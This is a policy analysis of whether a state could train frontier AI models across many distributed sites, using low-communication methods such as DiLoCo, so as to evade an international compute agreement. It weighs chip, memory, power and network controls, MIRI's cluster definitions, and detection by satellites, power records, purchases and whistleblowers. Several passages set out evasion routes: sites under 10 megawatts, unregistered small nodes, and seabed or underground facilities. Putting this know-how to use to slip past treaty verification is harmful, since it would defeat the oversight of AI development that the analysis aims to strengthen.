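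Epoch AI's estimate looks too low because its list of costs leaves out transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light and back. Every channel needs one at each end, which makes about 345,000 around the ring. At an assumed price of $10,000 each, they would add about $3.5 billion. That would still be less than 4% of construction costs, so Epoch AI is still right that a company that can afford 10 gigawatts of data centres can afford to connect them.

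### Which companies already train across sites

Several developers have trained leading models at more than one site. OpenAI did so for GPT-4.5, and Kryś and colleagues cite Google's Gemini 1.5 as another example, but the distances between the data centres aren't public. Some of the sites may be close together. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, has identified three Google sites around Council Bluffs in Iowa that are about 15 miles apart, and Epoch AI suspects that Google trained Gemini 2.5 in two to four neighbouring buildings. Sites that close together may still depend on the same part of the grid.

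Microsoft has gone further with a dedicated optical network for its Fairwater data centres. *Infinite scale* (2025), in which Microsoft describes the network, explains that large training jobs are outgrowing the power and space of a single facility. The network has 120,000 miles of fibre, some new and some, according to Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, bought years ago and repurposed. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the Wisconsin and Atlanta sites are roughly 700 miles apart and that Microsoft spread the network across regions to get enough power. Transformer quotes Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, as saying that Microsoft had signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fibre companies, which is far more than Epoch AI estimated its whole ring would cost.

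Other companies are building similar systems in 2026. DriveNets (2026), which sells networking equipment, announced that it had joined two clusters of NVIDIA H200 chips 52 miles apart so that their owner wasn't limited to the power available at one site. Meta's Prometheus in Ohio is a less useful precedent for a haven because it still needs all its power in one area. Hardwareluxx's *Meta Prometheus* describes a cluster of about a gigawatt that spans several buildings and chip generations. The cluster has already trained Meta's Muse models.

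Chinese companies have published some of the most detailed tests. China Telecom trained a 177-billion-parameter model over 500 kilometres of fibre, looped between sites in Tianjin and Beijing, according to Developing Telecoms' *China Telecom Completes Pilot Commercial Deployment of LLM Distributed Training*. *Real-World Validation of Long-Haul Cross-Datacenter Network for Large Language Model Training* (Lei, Xu and colleagues, 2026), from China Telecom and Huawei, describes a test at two sites 120 kilometres apart. The table compares these tests with NVIDIA's test of its 340-billion-parameter model.

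| Test | Distance | Chips | Performance compared with one site |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, 340 billion parameters | about 1,000 km | 3,072 | over 96% |
| China Telecom, 177 billion parameters | 500 km of looped fibre | 1,024 | 97% to 99% |
| Lei and colleagues | 120 km | 1,024 | about 97% |

All the results come from companies testing their own systems, but they agree well with each other and with Epoch AI's target of 5%. The main doubt is whether they would hold at the size of Epoch AI's design, which has about 3.7 million chips, more than a thousand times as many as NVIDIA used.

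The Chinese government is building a national computing network. Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) reports more than 70 high-capacity corridors between computing hubs and other regions. The plan is to put data centres close to wind and solar farms in places such as Inner Mongolia and Xinjiang, and to send computing results east instead of electricity. Bloomberg's *China preps $295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* describes a draft plan to connect scattered data centres by 2028, with at least 80% of the technology coming from local suppliers such as Huawei.

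The strongest claim comes from the director of a separate optical network that joins 40 Chinese cities. According to Gizmodo, he told a state newspaper that the network reaches 98% of the efficiency of a single centre. He gave training large models as one use for it, but the figure doesn't show that anyone has trained a leading model across 40 cities. It is clearer that China is building the sites and links for distributed training for economic reasons, and could use them in the same way if it ever became a haven.

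### Optics instead of concentrated power

A developer that follows Epoch AI's design no longer needs 10 gigawatts in one place, but it needs a lot of optical equipment. Besides the transceivers, the 23 sites would need about 5,500 of the fastest switches. The ring would take roughly 720,000 fibre miles, which is six times as many as Microsoft's Fairwater network if Microsoft counts each strand of fibre separately, as the industry usually does.

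The network equipment also has to be very reliable. In RCR Wireless' *Scale-up, scale-out, scale-across take centerstage at OFC* (2026), an Oracle engineer argued that the error rates that older network standards allow are no longer acceptable, because a single failure can send a large run back to its last saved copy. According to MEA Tech Watch's *China Telecom Deploys 800G/λ and C+L Technologies to Power Distributed Training*, China Telecom found in a 120-kilometre test that losing one 800-gigabit channel cut computing efficiency by more than 40%, and that a fibre break longer than a tenth of a second could stop training altogether. The company had to add equipment that reroutes traffic within 50 milliseconds.

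If this were the only way to train across distant sites, outsiders could control optical equipment instead of power at a single campus. Few havens could make hundreds of thousands of advanced transceivers. China probably could, given Huawei's part in these tests, but a smaller country would have to import them, and an order that large would be hard to disguise as an ordinary telecommunications purchase.

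### What low-communication training changes

Low-communication training removes most of the need for advanced optics. Suppose Epoch AI's 23 sites each trained a replica with DiLoCo and exchanged updates every 100 steps instead of every step. The update would still be 1.15 petabits, but the sites would have 480 seconds to send it:

72 trillion × 16 bits / (100 × 4.8 seconds) ≈ 2.4 terabits a second

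Three 800-gigabit channels in each direction could carry this traffic, compared with 7,500 in the original design. One pair of fibres would have plenty of spare capacity.

This comparison overstates DiLoCo's advantage, because only part of the saving comes from synchronising less often. Epoch AI's design has to send everything in less than a quarter of a second, while the DiLoCo calculation spreads the traffic over the whole period between synchronisations, as Streaming DiLoCo tries to do. The table shows the two effects separately.

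| Method | Speed needed on each link | 800-gigabit channels |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's design, with 250 milliseconds to synchronise | 6,000 terabits a second | 7,500 |
| Full gradients at every step, spread over the whole step | 240 terabits a second | 300 |
| DiLoCo, every 100 steps, 16-bit numbers | 2.4 terabits a second | 3 |
| DiLoCo, every 100 steps, 4-bit numbers | 0.6 terabits a second | 1 |

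Spreading out the traffic cuts the bandwidth needed by a factor of 25, and synchronising every 100 steps cuts it by a further factor of 100. Ordinary training couldn't achieve all of the first reduction, because the gradients aren't ready until late in each step. Even the 300 channels in the second row would be a large order, but five pairs of fibres could carry them.

The figures for DiLoCo are calculations, and nobody has tested the method near this scale. The model would have 1,000 times as many parameters as Covenant-72B, and 23 replicas is more than anyone has tried with a large model. In a simulation by Douillard and his team, Decoupled DiLoCo cut the bandwidth needed for training across eight data centres from 198 to 0.84 gigabits a second. This supports the traffic estimate but does not show how well a 72-trillion-parameter model would learn.

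If the method works at that size, the links could be quite ordinary. China Telecom's 500-kilometre test used a 3.2-terabit-per-second line for a 177-billion-parameter model. On paper, the same line could carry the DiLoCo traffic for a model 400 times as large. Short breaks in the link would also matter much less, because a message that has eight minutes to arrive can wait a few seconds for a new route. Outsiders who couldn't control power at a single campus would therefore have little chance of controlling the optics either.

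### Dividing 100 megawatts

A state haven might plan for less power, such as 100 megawatts. By Epoch AI's figures, that is enough to power about 37,000 of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, along with cooling and other equipment. At Covenant-72B's efficiency, the chips could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, a third of the estimated training compute for Grok 4. The table shows how much power each site would have to draw if the haven divided the chips equally. The last column is only a rough guide, since grids differ.

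| Sites | Load per site | Typical electrical equipment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 megawatts | transmission connection and large transformers |
| 5 | 20 megawatts | a substation with a medium-sized transformer |
| 20 | 5 megawatts | a few pad-mounted transformers |
| 100 | 1 megawatt | one pad-mounted transformer |

A single site would need transformers in the class where shortages are worst. Transformers Magazine's *Transformer Shortage Fuels Grid Investment* (2026) cites BloombergNEF's finding that waits for units of 100 megavolt-amperes and above, enough for roughly 100 megawatts, have more than doubled since 2019. Splitting the load across five sites would already avoid that class. Going from 20 sites to 100 helps much less, because equipment for 5 megawatts is already fairly common and more replicas would waste more compute. The earlier ten-site example, with 100,000 chips, would need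 about 270 megawatts in total. A single site drawing that much would face the longest US queue, while each of the ten sites would draw only 27 megawatts.

The total doesn't fall. A 100-day run at 100 megawatts uses

100 megawatts × 2,400 hours = 240 gigawatt-hours

however many sites share it. If training the replicas separately meant that the run needed 25% more compute, it would use 300 gigawatt-hours, and the haven would have to find 125 megawatts or train for 125 days.

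Distribution helps most when a country has enough electricity overall but can't deliver it to one place. Almost any industrial country could spare 100 megawatts, possibly without building new power stations. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the US grid could supply 76 gigawatts to new data centres if they reduced their use for about 22 hours a year, when demand is highest. A haven's grid might have similar spare capacity, though a country with regular blackouts would have less. For a 10-gigawatt run, most countries would have to build new power stations wherever they put the chips, and outsiders could still restrict equipment and fuel for those stations.

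### Would a haven still want a large campus?

Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses when they can get enough power, and to spread a run across regions mainly when it needs more than 10 gigawatts. Long links between sites add points of failure and complicate scheduling work and saving copies of the model. Each site needs its own permits, workers and materials, and the fibre may need permission from every state it crosses. Distant sites are also limited to training methods that tolerate slow communication. At least some developers also favour single campuses. Crusoe is building a 1.8-gigawatt site in Wyoming that it says could grow to 10 gigawatts.

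Permits would be a minor problem for a haven, because its government could approve its own sites and fibre routes. The government could also order a state utility to connect the sites, whereas American utilities worry that an AI company might go bankrupt before it has paid for new lines. Extra points of failure would matter less with low-communication training, since a site can drop out and return without stopping the others.

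Each site needs its own team to build and maintain it, and a haven could find skilled workers and materials harder to get than a company would, especially in a small country under sanctions. Splitting chips across sites also reduces flexibility, so a haven would fall behind if the best future training methods required constant communication among all the chips. For now, training is moving away from that requirement, because reinforcement learning works well on scattered chips.

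Transformer argues that the push for giant data centres, despite the difficulty of powering them, shows that distributed training has substantial drawbacks. This is reasonable evidence about companies that are free to choose, but weaker evidence about a government that can't buy large electrical transformers or fears for the safety of a single, visible site. A small country also has less choice about where to put a large load. Epoch AI notes that large clusters can change their power use by hundreds of megawatts, which could destabilise a small grid if the whole change happened in one place.

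But some countries could build a large campus without buying much new power equipment. Epoch AI mentions an aluminium smelter in Saudi Arabia that draws 1.2 gigawatts and one in Bahrain that draws 1.6. A haven with a smelter that size could close it and use its power connection for chips. Some of the electrical equipment would need replacing, but the power stations and lines would already be there. Refusing to sell the haven large turbines would therefore do little to stop the campus, even if low-communication training didn't exist.

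## What a haven still needs: chips and memory

A haven that trains across several sites needs at least as many AI chips as one that trains at a single site, and usually more. Controls on chip sales therefore remain useful even where controls on networks and power have weakened. But the largest training run with a public estimate would occupy less than 2% of the world's AI chips for 100 days, so an embargo has to be fairly tight to prevent a run of that size. Memory is also a limit because each node has to hold a full copy of the model, though this mostly affects developers with small nodes.

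### Does distribution make chips matter more?

Kryś and colleagues point out that low-communication training changes how developers can use compute without reducing the amount they need. They expect the biggest cloud companies to stay ahead, since these companies own far more chips and can adopt any useful new method themselves. Export controls on chips should therefore stay relevant. Rahman argues that distribution makes chip controls more effective. A distributed run wastes some compute, so it needs more hardware than a centralised one and is harder to equip with untracked chips.

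A haven with eight or ten sites, though, needs only about 25% to 50% more hardware, based on the earlier estimates for eight replicas.

Distributed training also helps the haven by letting it combine chips at separate sites in a single large run. In the earlier example of ten sites with 10,000 chips each, ordinary training over slow lines could use only one site per run. DiLoCo could use all 100,000 chips, which would be worth about 67,000 chips at one site even after a 50% penalty. The haven still needs more chips than a rival with a single large campus, but it can put nearly seven times as much computing power into one run as it could with ordinary training. Outsiders therefore have to worry about a country's total number of chips, even if they are scattered.

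The table shows how many chips a 100-day training run would need at Covenant-72B's efficiency, before any penalty for distribution. It counts a B200 as 2.2 H100s and assumes that 16 million H100-equivalents were operating worldwide at the end of 2025.

| Training run | B200 chips | H100-equivalents | Share of the world's chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 230 | 500 | 0.003% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,300 | 5,100 | 0.03% |
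| 10²⁶ FLOP | 23,000 | 51,000 | 0.3% |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) | 116,000 | 250,000 | 1.6% |

A chip embargo could plausibly keep most countries from training a model on the scale of Grok 4. Keeping every country below 10²⁵ FLOP would be far harder, because three chips in every 10,000 would be enough to reach that threshold. In either case, a haven that trained for the two years Rahman considers possible under a strict agreement would need only about a seventh as many chips.

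### The world's stock of chips

In December 2025, Epoch AI counted 15.7 million H100-equivalents worldwide, with less than 2% of them in the largest data centre. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) later raised the total to about 20 million sold by the end of 2025. Chips take a few months to install, so it estimates that between 12 and 16 million were running. It also estimates that Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana has about 500,000, which would be 3% to 4% of the running total. The largest sites therefore hold a somewhat bigger share than in the earlier count, but nearly all of the world's AI compute is still outside them.

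These totals are rough. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts chips to H100-equivalents by comparing their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic with that of an H100. It uses the manufacturers' specifications, and real performance can be quite different. The count covers only the five largest chip designers and includes chips that have since worn out.

The world's stock of AI chips roughly tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI expects similar growth in 2026. At that rate, a haven that could buy no new chips would lose two thirds of its share of the stock in a year, even though its old chips would keep working for several years. An embargo therefore works slowly, by leaving the haven further behind. It would work even more slowly if an agreement also limited how many chips everyone else could buy.

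Ownership of AI chips is concentrated, which should help with enforcement. In *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. It puts Google's share alone at about a quarter and Chinese companies' share at just over 5%. But these figures count chips by owner rather than location, and some American companies keep chips abroad. A government that decided to break an agreement could seize the data centres on its territory. The US government could refuse to send spare parts, but it would struggle to get the chips back.

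### States, tenants and volunteers

A state is in the strongest position because it can order chip owners to contribute. China, for example, has spent years gathering chips under American export controls. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, about an eighth of all the compute sold worldwide.

| Source of China's compute | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
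|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |

The total could plausibly be anywhere from 1.8 to 4.8 million. Smuggling is especially hard to measure. ChinaTalk raised its estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 because of one reported scheme to sell $2.6 billion of NVIDIA chips to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a higher median, 660,000, for all smuggling through 2025.

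About 1.8 million of the 2.8 million are inside China, seven times what a run the size of Grok 4 would need. On either median, the smuggled chips alone would be enough. So outsiders can't rely on chip controls to stop China from doing one very large run. The controls could still limit how many such runs China can do, and how much compute it has left for experiments and for running the finished models.

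Smuggled chips presumably arrive in many separate lots, and NVIDIA won't service large clusters of them. Low-communication training would make it easier to use scattered chips, but it wouldn't help with repairs.

Few other countries could make up for an embargo with their own chips. Huawei chips account for about 700,000 of the 904,000 Chinese-made H100-equivalents, and ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese chips perform as well as specified. A smaller haven without a chip industry would have to import or smuggle every chip, so an embargo would hurt it much more than China.

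A haven's companies could also rent chips in other countries. Renting is normal for large developers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, which at the end of 2025 was about 1.7 million and 1.2 million H100-equivalents respectively. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent xAI's entire Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. That capacity is more than enough for a training run the size of Grok 4, and a rich state could afford it.

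The chips China rents abroad are probably suitable for large-scale training, although ChinaTalk thinks long-distance delays rule this out. A large foreign cluster can train a model on its own, and a developer can combine several using DiLoCo, which delay hardly affects. A better reason to discount rented chips is that someone else can switch them off. A haven that openly breached an agreement would probably lose access quickly, provided that the host country cooperated. The greater risk is that a training run starts before anyone knows who the customer is. ChinaTalk describes current controls on remote access as weak or non-existent, and recommends requiring cloud companies to identify their customers.

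Volunteers are a much weaker source. At its peak, Folding@home had about 280,000 graphics cards and 4.8 million ordinary processors, according to Kryś and colleagues. Its top speed equals that of about 4,900 B200s running at Covenant-72B's efficiency. Kryś and colleagues warn against treating the two kinds of computing as interchangeable, so even this comparison may be too generous. A network that attracted as much investment as Bitcoin, about $30 billion, could buy roughly 370,000 Blackwell chips, but its owners would expect a return. Epoch AI thinks much of the world's AI compute may sit idle for long periods, but doubts that a volunteer project could obtain more than a fraction of it.

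### Older and mixed chips

A haven under embargo has only the chips it bought beforehand, which may be from several generations and different manufacturers. Tests by Google DeepMind and Pluralis suggest that it could combine them in one training run, though the tests used small models. Rahman warns that mixing would also let a developer add old, unregistered chips to a registered cluster and cross a compute threshold without the regulator knowing.

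The old chips provide little computing power, however. If the world's stock tripled in 2025, chips sold before then made up only a third of it by the end of the year. China legally bought about 198,000 of NVIDIA's A100 chips before the 2022 export controls, which together have the computing power of about 62,000 H100s. That would be enough for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, a quarter of the compute Grok 4 needed.

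Reinforcement learning could make some of these weaker chips more valuable than the count suggests. After the United States tightened its rules in 2023, NVIDIA designed the H20 for the Chinese market, with slow arithmetic but very fast memory. ChinaTalk estimates that China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. But it considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 at running models, and most of the work in reinforcement learning is running the model. If an H20 merely matches an H100 at generating attempts, China's H20s equal 1.5 million H100s for that job, nearly seven times the 224,000 figure. A haven could spread them over many sites and save its best chips for pre-training.

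### Why memory limits the size of the model

At a single site, extra chips add both computing power and memory to a common pool, so they let a developer train a larger model. In DiLoCo, an extra node adds computing power, but the model must still fit on one node. The developer can avoid this limit by splitting the model between nodes, but this creates much more network traffic and may cause some loss of quality.

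The Chinchilla ratio gives the best model size for each amount of compute. Since such a run takes 120*N*² FLOP,

*N* = √(FLOP / 120)

Rahman's simulator fits a model of about 91 billion parameters into 1,280 gigabytes, or 14 bytes per parameter. That is more than the ten bytes counted earlier, presumably because a node also needs room for intermediate results. At 14 bytes per parameter, each replica would need this much memory.

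| Training run | Best model size | Memory per replica |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 91 billion parameters | 1.3 terabytes |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 290 billion | 4.0 terabytes |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 910 billion | 12.8 terabytes |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 trillion | 29 terabytes |

A Blackwell rack has 13.8 terabytes of memory, just enough to train a model of the best size for 10²⁶ FLOP. A haven with complete racks that can connect two or three of them at each site would therefore have little trouble with memory up to the scale of Grok 4. Developers with small nodes would have to train models too small for their compute, which Rahman estimates would waste nearly four fifths of that compute at 10²⁶ FLOP.

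Mixture-of-experts models need more memory than the table suggests, because a replica has to store even the weights it doesn't use for a given token. The hypothetical model in Epoch AI's ten-gigawatt design has 72 trillion parameters, 18 times as many as it uses for any one token. At 14 bytes per parameter, a replica would take up about a petabyte, or 73 Blackwell racks. A large site could provide that, but a network of small nodes couldn't without splitting the model very finely.

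### Controls on memory and on links inside a node

Kryś and colleagues suggest export controls on both chips and fast memory. They note that this memory can account for nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips. Its cost already makes those chips too expensive for many developers.

Memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its memory, mainly determines how fast a model generates text, so limiting it would slow reinforcement learning. The American rule of January 2026 limits bandwidth for chips going to China. Memory capacity determines how large a replica a node can hold, so limiting it would do more to restrict pre-training on small nodes.

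A haven that buys finished chips gets the HBM with them, so a separate control on HBM would add little to a chip embargo. The control would matter more to a haven that makes its own chips and has to import the memory. Such a haven could build chips with less memory, but it would then need to connect more of them to hold the same model.

Those chips would also need fast links. Sixteen H100s can pool their 1,280 gigabytes of memory only if they exchange data quickly enough to work on one replica. Without such links, each chip is a separate node with 80 gigabytes, enough to train a model of less than 6 billion parameters. An export rule aimed at low-communication training would therefore work better if it limited the total memory connected by fast links rather than the memory of each chip. The rule would have to cover whole servers and racks, because manufacturers sell the links as part of them.

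Such a rule would be awkward for people who only want to run models. At 16 bits per weight, running a model takes about 2 bytes of memory per parameter, a seventh of what training takes. A node needs about 1.3 terabytes just to hold DeepSeek-V3's weights, which is enough memory to train a model of nearly 100 billion parameters, larger than Covenant-72B. Sarbakysh and Moskvin found a far wider gap between training and running a model when they measured communication, so memory is a much less precise way to distinguish the two.

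Memory limits would hardly affect the generation of attempts in reinforcement learning. Kryś and colleagues point out that an Apple computer with 512 gigabytes of memory can run DeepSeek-R1. The model's 671 billion weights would have to average about six bits or fewer to fit, and one such machine would be slow. But the computer's memory isn't HBM, so controls on HBM wouldn't restrict it.

### How rules define a cluster

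Governments can also require owners to register large groups of chips, but they have to define what counts as a group. Executive Order 14110, in force in the United States from October 2023 to January 2025, covered clusters that exceeded a minimum network speed and could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second, roughly 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. The law firm Mayer Brown (2024) quotes the order as requiring "networking of over 100 Gbit/s", and says the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) raised this to 300 in the detailed reporting rules it proposed in 2024. Rahman gives 300 for both the order and the proposed rules.

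According to the law firm Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*, the proposed rule counted machines as one cluster if they were "transitively connected" by fast data-centre networking. Two machines were transitively connected if a chain of fast links ran between them. This definition made sense when training needed such links everywhere. Sites that train one model over slower lines would have counted as separate clusters, although the order separately required developers to report any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP.

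MIRI's proposed international agreement of 2025 would ban pre-training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a threshold about 6,300 times lower than the American one. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if more than 25 gigabits a second can pass between their servers, or if they work together over a network. MIRI chose 25 gigabits because it is slower than the networks built for AI but faster than almost any connection outside a data centre.

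The last of those conditions already covers distributed training, however slow the connection, but proving that it applies is hard. The owner of an unregistered group of chips below the limit could deny that it was working with any others, and the speed of its connection would no longer show whether that was true. The ten large sites in the earlier example would need only about 19 gigabits a second each, so a cutoff of 25 gigabits a second can't distinguish chips that train together from chips that don't.

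Another weakness was that the definition counted only arithmetic speed and ignored memory. Chips differ in how much memory they have for their speed, and Rahman found that a group of chips just below the limit could have more than three times the memory of 16 H100s, enough to train a model of up to 240 billion parameters. In 2026, MIRI amended the definition to also cover any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. This cuts the largest model that fits in an unregistered node to about 91 billion parameters.

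By the formula above, 91 billion parameters is almost exactly the best size for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in MIRI's agreement. This may be a coincidence, since MIRI says only that it matched the memory of 16 H100s. It still helps the agreement, because anyone who used unregistered nodes to exceed the limit would have to train a model that was too small or split a larger one between nodes.

Rahman estimates that the amendment would force an evader to use about five times as many nodes to get an equally good model, and would raise the cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP run by roughly 50%. MIRI's announcement, published a month earlier, says the cost "nearly doubles". Both figures come from the same simulator, and nobody has tested them in practice. A 50% increase would take the hardware bill from $31 million to about $46 million, which wouldn't deter a government or a large company. The extra nodes probably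 matter more, because each one needs a site, equipment and staff.

None of these definitions would bind a haven, whose government could refuse to register anything. They would help indirectly, because the countries that do take part would keep track of the chips within their borders, and unregistered chips are the easiest to sell to a haven or use on its behalf.

### Counting everything one party controls

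A regulator could instead add up all the chips that one company or person controls, wherever they are. Splitting them into small groups wouldn't lower the total, and inspectors wouldn't have to prove that two groups were training the same model. Rahman compares using many small clusters to breaking a large payment into small ones to avoid financial reporting rules.

A limit on an owner's total chips could be higher than a limit on a single cluster. At Covenant-72B's efficiency, 16 H100-equivalents could perform about 2.3 × 10²³ FLOP in two years, less than a quarter of the 10²⁴ FLOP that MIRI's agreement would ban. MIRI needs such a low limit largely because an owner might have many clusters. If the regulator counted all of them together, an owner would need about 70 H100-equivalents to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in the same time. The regulator would want to set the limit somewhat below 70, since a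 good developer could use its chips more efficiently, but small laboratories and companies would still have more freedom than under a limit of 16.

Rahman expects the memory threshold to burden few ordinary users, because workstations with four to eight chips, standard servers with 640 gigabytes and rendering farms without HBM would all fall below it. (Rahman also writes that only clusters with 4,000 gigabytes or more would have to register, which doesn't match the threshold of 1,280 gigabytes.) That fit the H100 generation, but a server with eight B200s has about 1,500 gigabytes of memory and the computing power of 18 H100s, so it exceeds both the memory and computing limits. A university department that bought one such server would have to register it and accept monitoring. If MIRI kept its limits fixed as chips improved, they would eventually cover machines with only a few chips.

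Counting by party also has problems. The rule would have to define control, because counting only the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic own would miss most of what they use. It would also have to cover subsidiaries and front companies, so regulators would need reliable records of who holds each chip. A university might have to add up machines that belong to dozens of unconnected research groups. The rule would also miss volunteer networks, in which no single contributor has many chips, unless it applied to whoever organises the run. Regulators would probably need both a total limit for each party and a threshold for each cluster, with the cluster threshold as a check when ownership is unclear.

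## What happens to the detection of forbidden training

Dividing a training run among several sites makes it harder to notice only if each site is small. If a government trained at ten large sites, they would still be fairly easy to see from space. A developer with hundreds of small sites could avoid detection through satellite images and power records, so investigators would have to rely more on purchase records, informants and registers of chips. How much they could learn from these depends on whether the host government helps them.

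### Who is hiding from whom

If a haven's government announces that it is going ahead with forbidden training, other countries don't have to discover it. Stopping it then depends on whether they have enough leverage. They would still want to know where the chips are. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, point out that deterrence depends on being able to locate a rival's computing power.

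A government might instead host the training and deny it. It controls the police, the airspace and probably the electricity company, so outsiders would have to rely on satellite images, foreign records and people willing to talk. The government has to choose between large sites, which train efficiently, and small ones, which are harder to notice.

A private developer hiding from its own government is in a weaker position, because that government can search buildings, demand electricity records and question cloud companies. Most of Rahman's analysis concerns a developer of this kind, so its findings don't apply directly to a haven.

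### Satellite and thermal images

A data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, and its cooling equipment is the main feature that distinguishes it from other buildings in satellite images. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how this signal weakens as sites shrink. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and fits in roughly 2,000 square metres, but needs cooling equipment normally found on much larger buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A site a tenth as powerful can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and a site a hundredth as powerful has no distinctive feature on the outside.

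Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts. They acknowledge that the figure comes from a single public analysis, in which an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Four is a tiny sample, and intelligence agencies may well do better.

In the earlier example of ten sites with 10,000 chips each, every site would draw about 27 megawatts, so satellites would probably find them all. The haven could hide the sites by keeping each below 10 megawatts, but it would then need nearly three times as many, and the extra replicas would waste more compute.

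Satellites may not be enough to detect smaller training runs, even when each run uses a single site. Based on the earlier estimate for 100 megawatts, a 10-megawatt site could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, which is 16 times the limit in MIRI's proposed agreement. That amount grows as chips improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that computing per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year, which would be about tenfold in five years.

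These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten say that deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out, though they think hiding one at the upper end would be difficult.

Teague and colleagues considered hiding a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed and found that power and cooling would be manageable, but repairs would not. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, unexpected failures interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, and many common faults in such clusters require someone to unplug or clean a part by hand. Heat from an underwater site would be hard to detect except in calm, shallow water. Outsiders would be more likely to notice the construction, because few shipyards can build the hulls and only about 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables. Teague and colleagues think a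 government would be more likely to choose an underground site or one disguised as a factory.

### Power records and network traffic

Electricity records can reveal a data centre because its demand stays high day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But other customers, such as cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and telephone exchanges, also have steady demand. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 137 cryptocurrency sites in the United States, some drawing up to 500 megawatts.

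Smaller sites also have far more lookalikes. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates that the world has 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. An investigator could check every site above 10 megawatts. At the lower threshold, millions of ordinary businesses also draw about 0.1 megawatts.

This method needs the electricity company's cooperation. A private developer's government can demand that cooperation, but a haven's opponents can't. A government could also avoid the grid by generating its own power. Scher and Thiergart note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts, and 100,000 H100s need only about 130 megawatts.

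Network traffic is an even weaker signal. Most of it is encrypted, so a monitor can see how much data passes between two addresses but not what it contains. Low-communication training keeps the volume down, and by Rahman's figures an ordinary household connection can easily carry the traffic from a small node. Timing isn't a reliable clue either, because replicas can exchange updates at irregular intervals without slowing the run. Rahman says the problem seems to favour the evader, though more research might change that.

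A haven's large sites would send much more data, but other data centres do too, and the traffic would stay on the haven's own lines. Monitoring traffic works better inside a data centre that inspectors already watch, because they know how much traffic to expect there.

### Money and suppliers

Large purchases leave records. Rahman estimates that training on the scale of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with small unregistered nodes would take about $441 million of hardware, and considers private spending of that size easy to detect in a market economy. This argument is less convincing for small runs, because the $1.6 million that Rahman gives for 10²⁴ FLOP would be an unremarkable purchase for many companies. A government could also hide a much larger sum in a military budget.

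Data centres need many specialised parts besides chips, so their suppliers are another source of information. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests combining suppliers' documents with satellite images, news reports and social media posts to find sites worth inspecting. Distributing training probably weakens this source too, since smaller sites can use more ordinary equipment.

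Investigators can also track the chips. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes a Reuters report that US authorities had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments they thought likely to be diverted to China.

Chip smuggling to China suggests roughly how much such methods miss. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, of which indictments and journalism account for nearly 300,000. If that is right, public investigations have found less than half of the smuggled chips, and often only after they had arrived.

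### Staff and informants

More sites need more people to install and repair the equipment, and any of them might report forbidden training. Rahman therefore thinks that distribution makes whistleblowing more effective. One model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays informants 10% to 30% of any resulting penalty and protects them from retaliation. In May 2026 the US Senate unanimously passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward people who report chip smuggling (Fang, 2026, *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling*). Rahman wants a similar programme for forbidden training.

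How much this helps depends on the number of sites. The main results in Rahman's paper range from two nodes for 10²⁴ FLOP to about 4,700 for 10²⁶, though MIRI's announcement of the work says that an evader would need tens of thousands of nodes and couldn't possibly guarantee every technician's silence. A small trusted team could look after two sites, but a secret that involves thousands would be very hard to keep.

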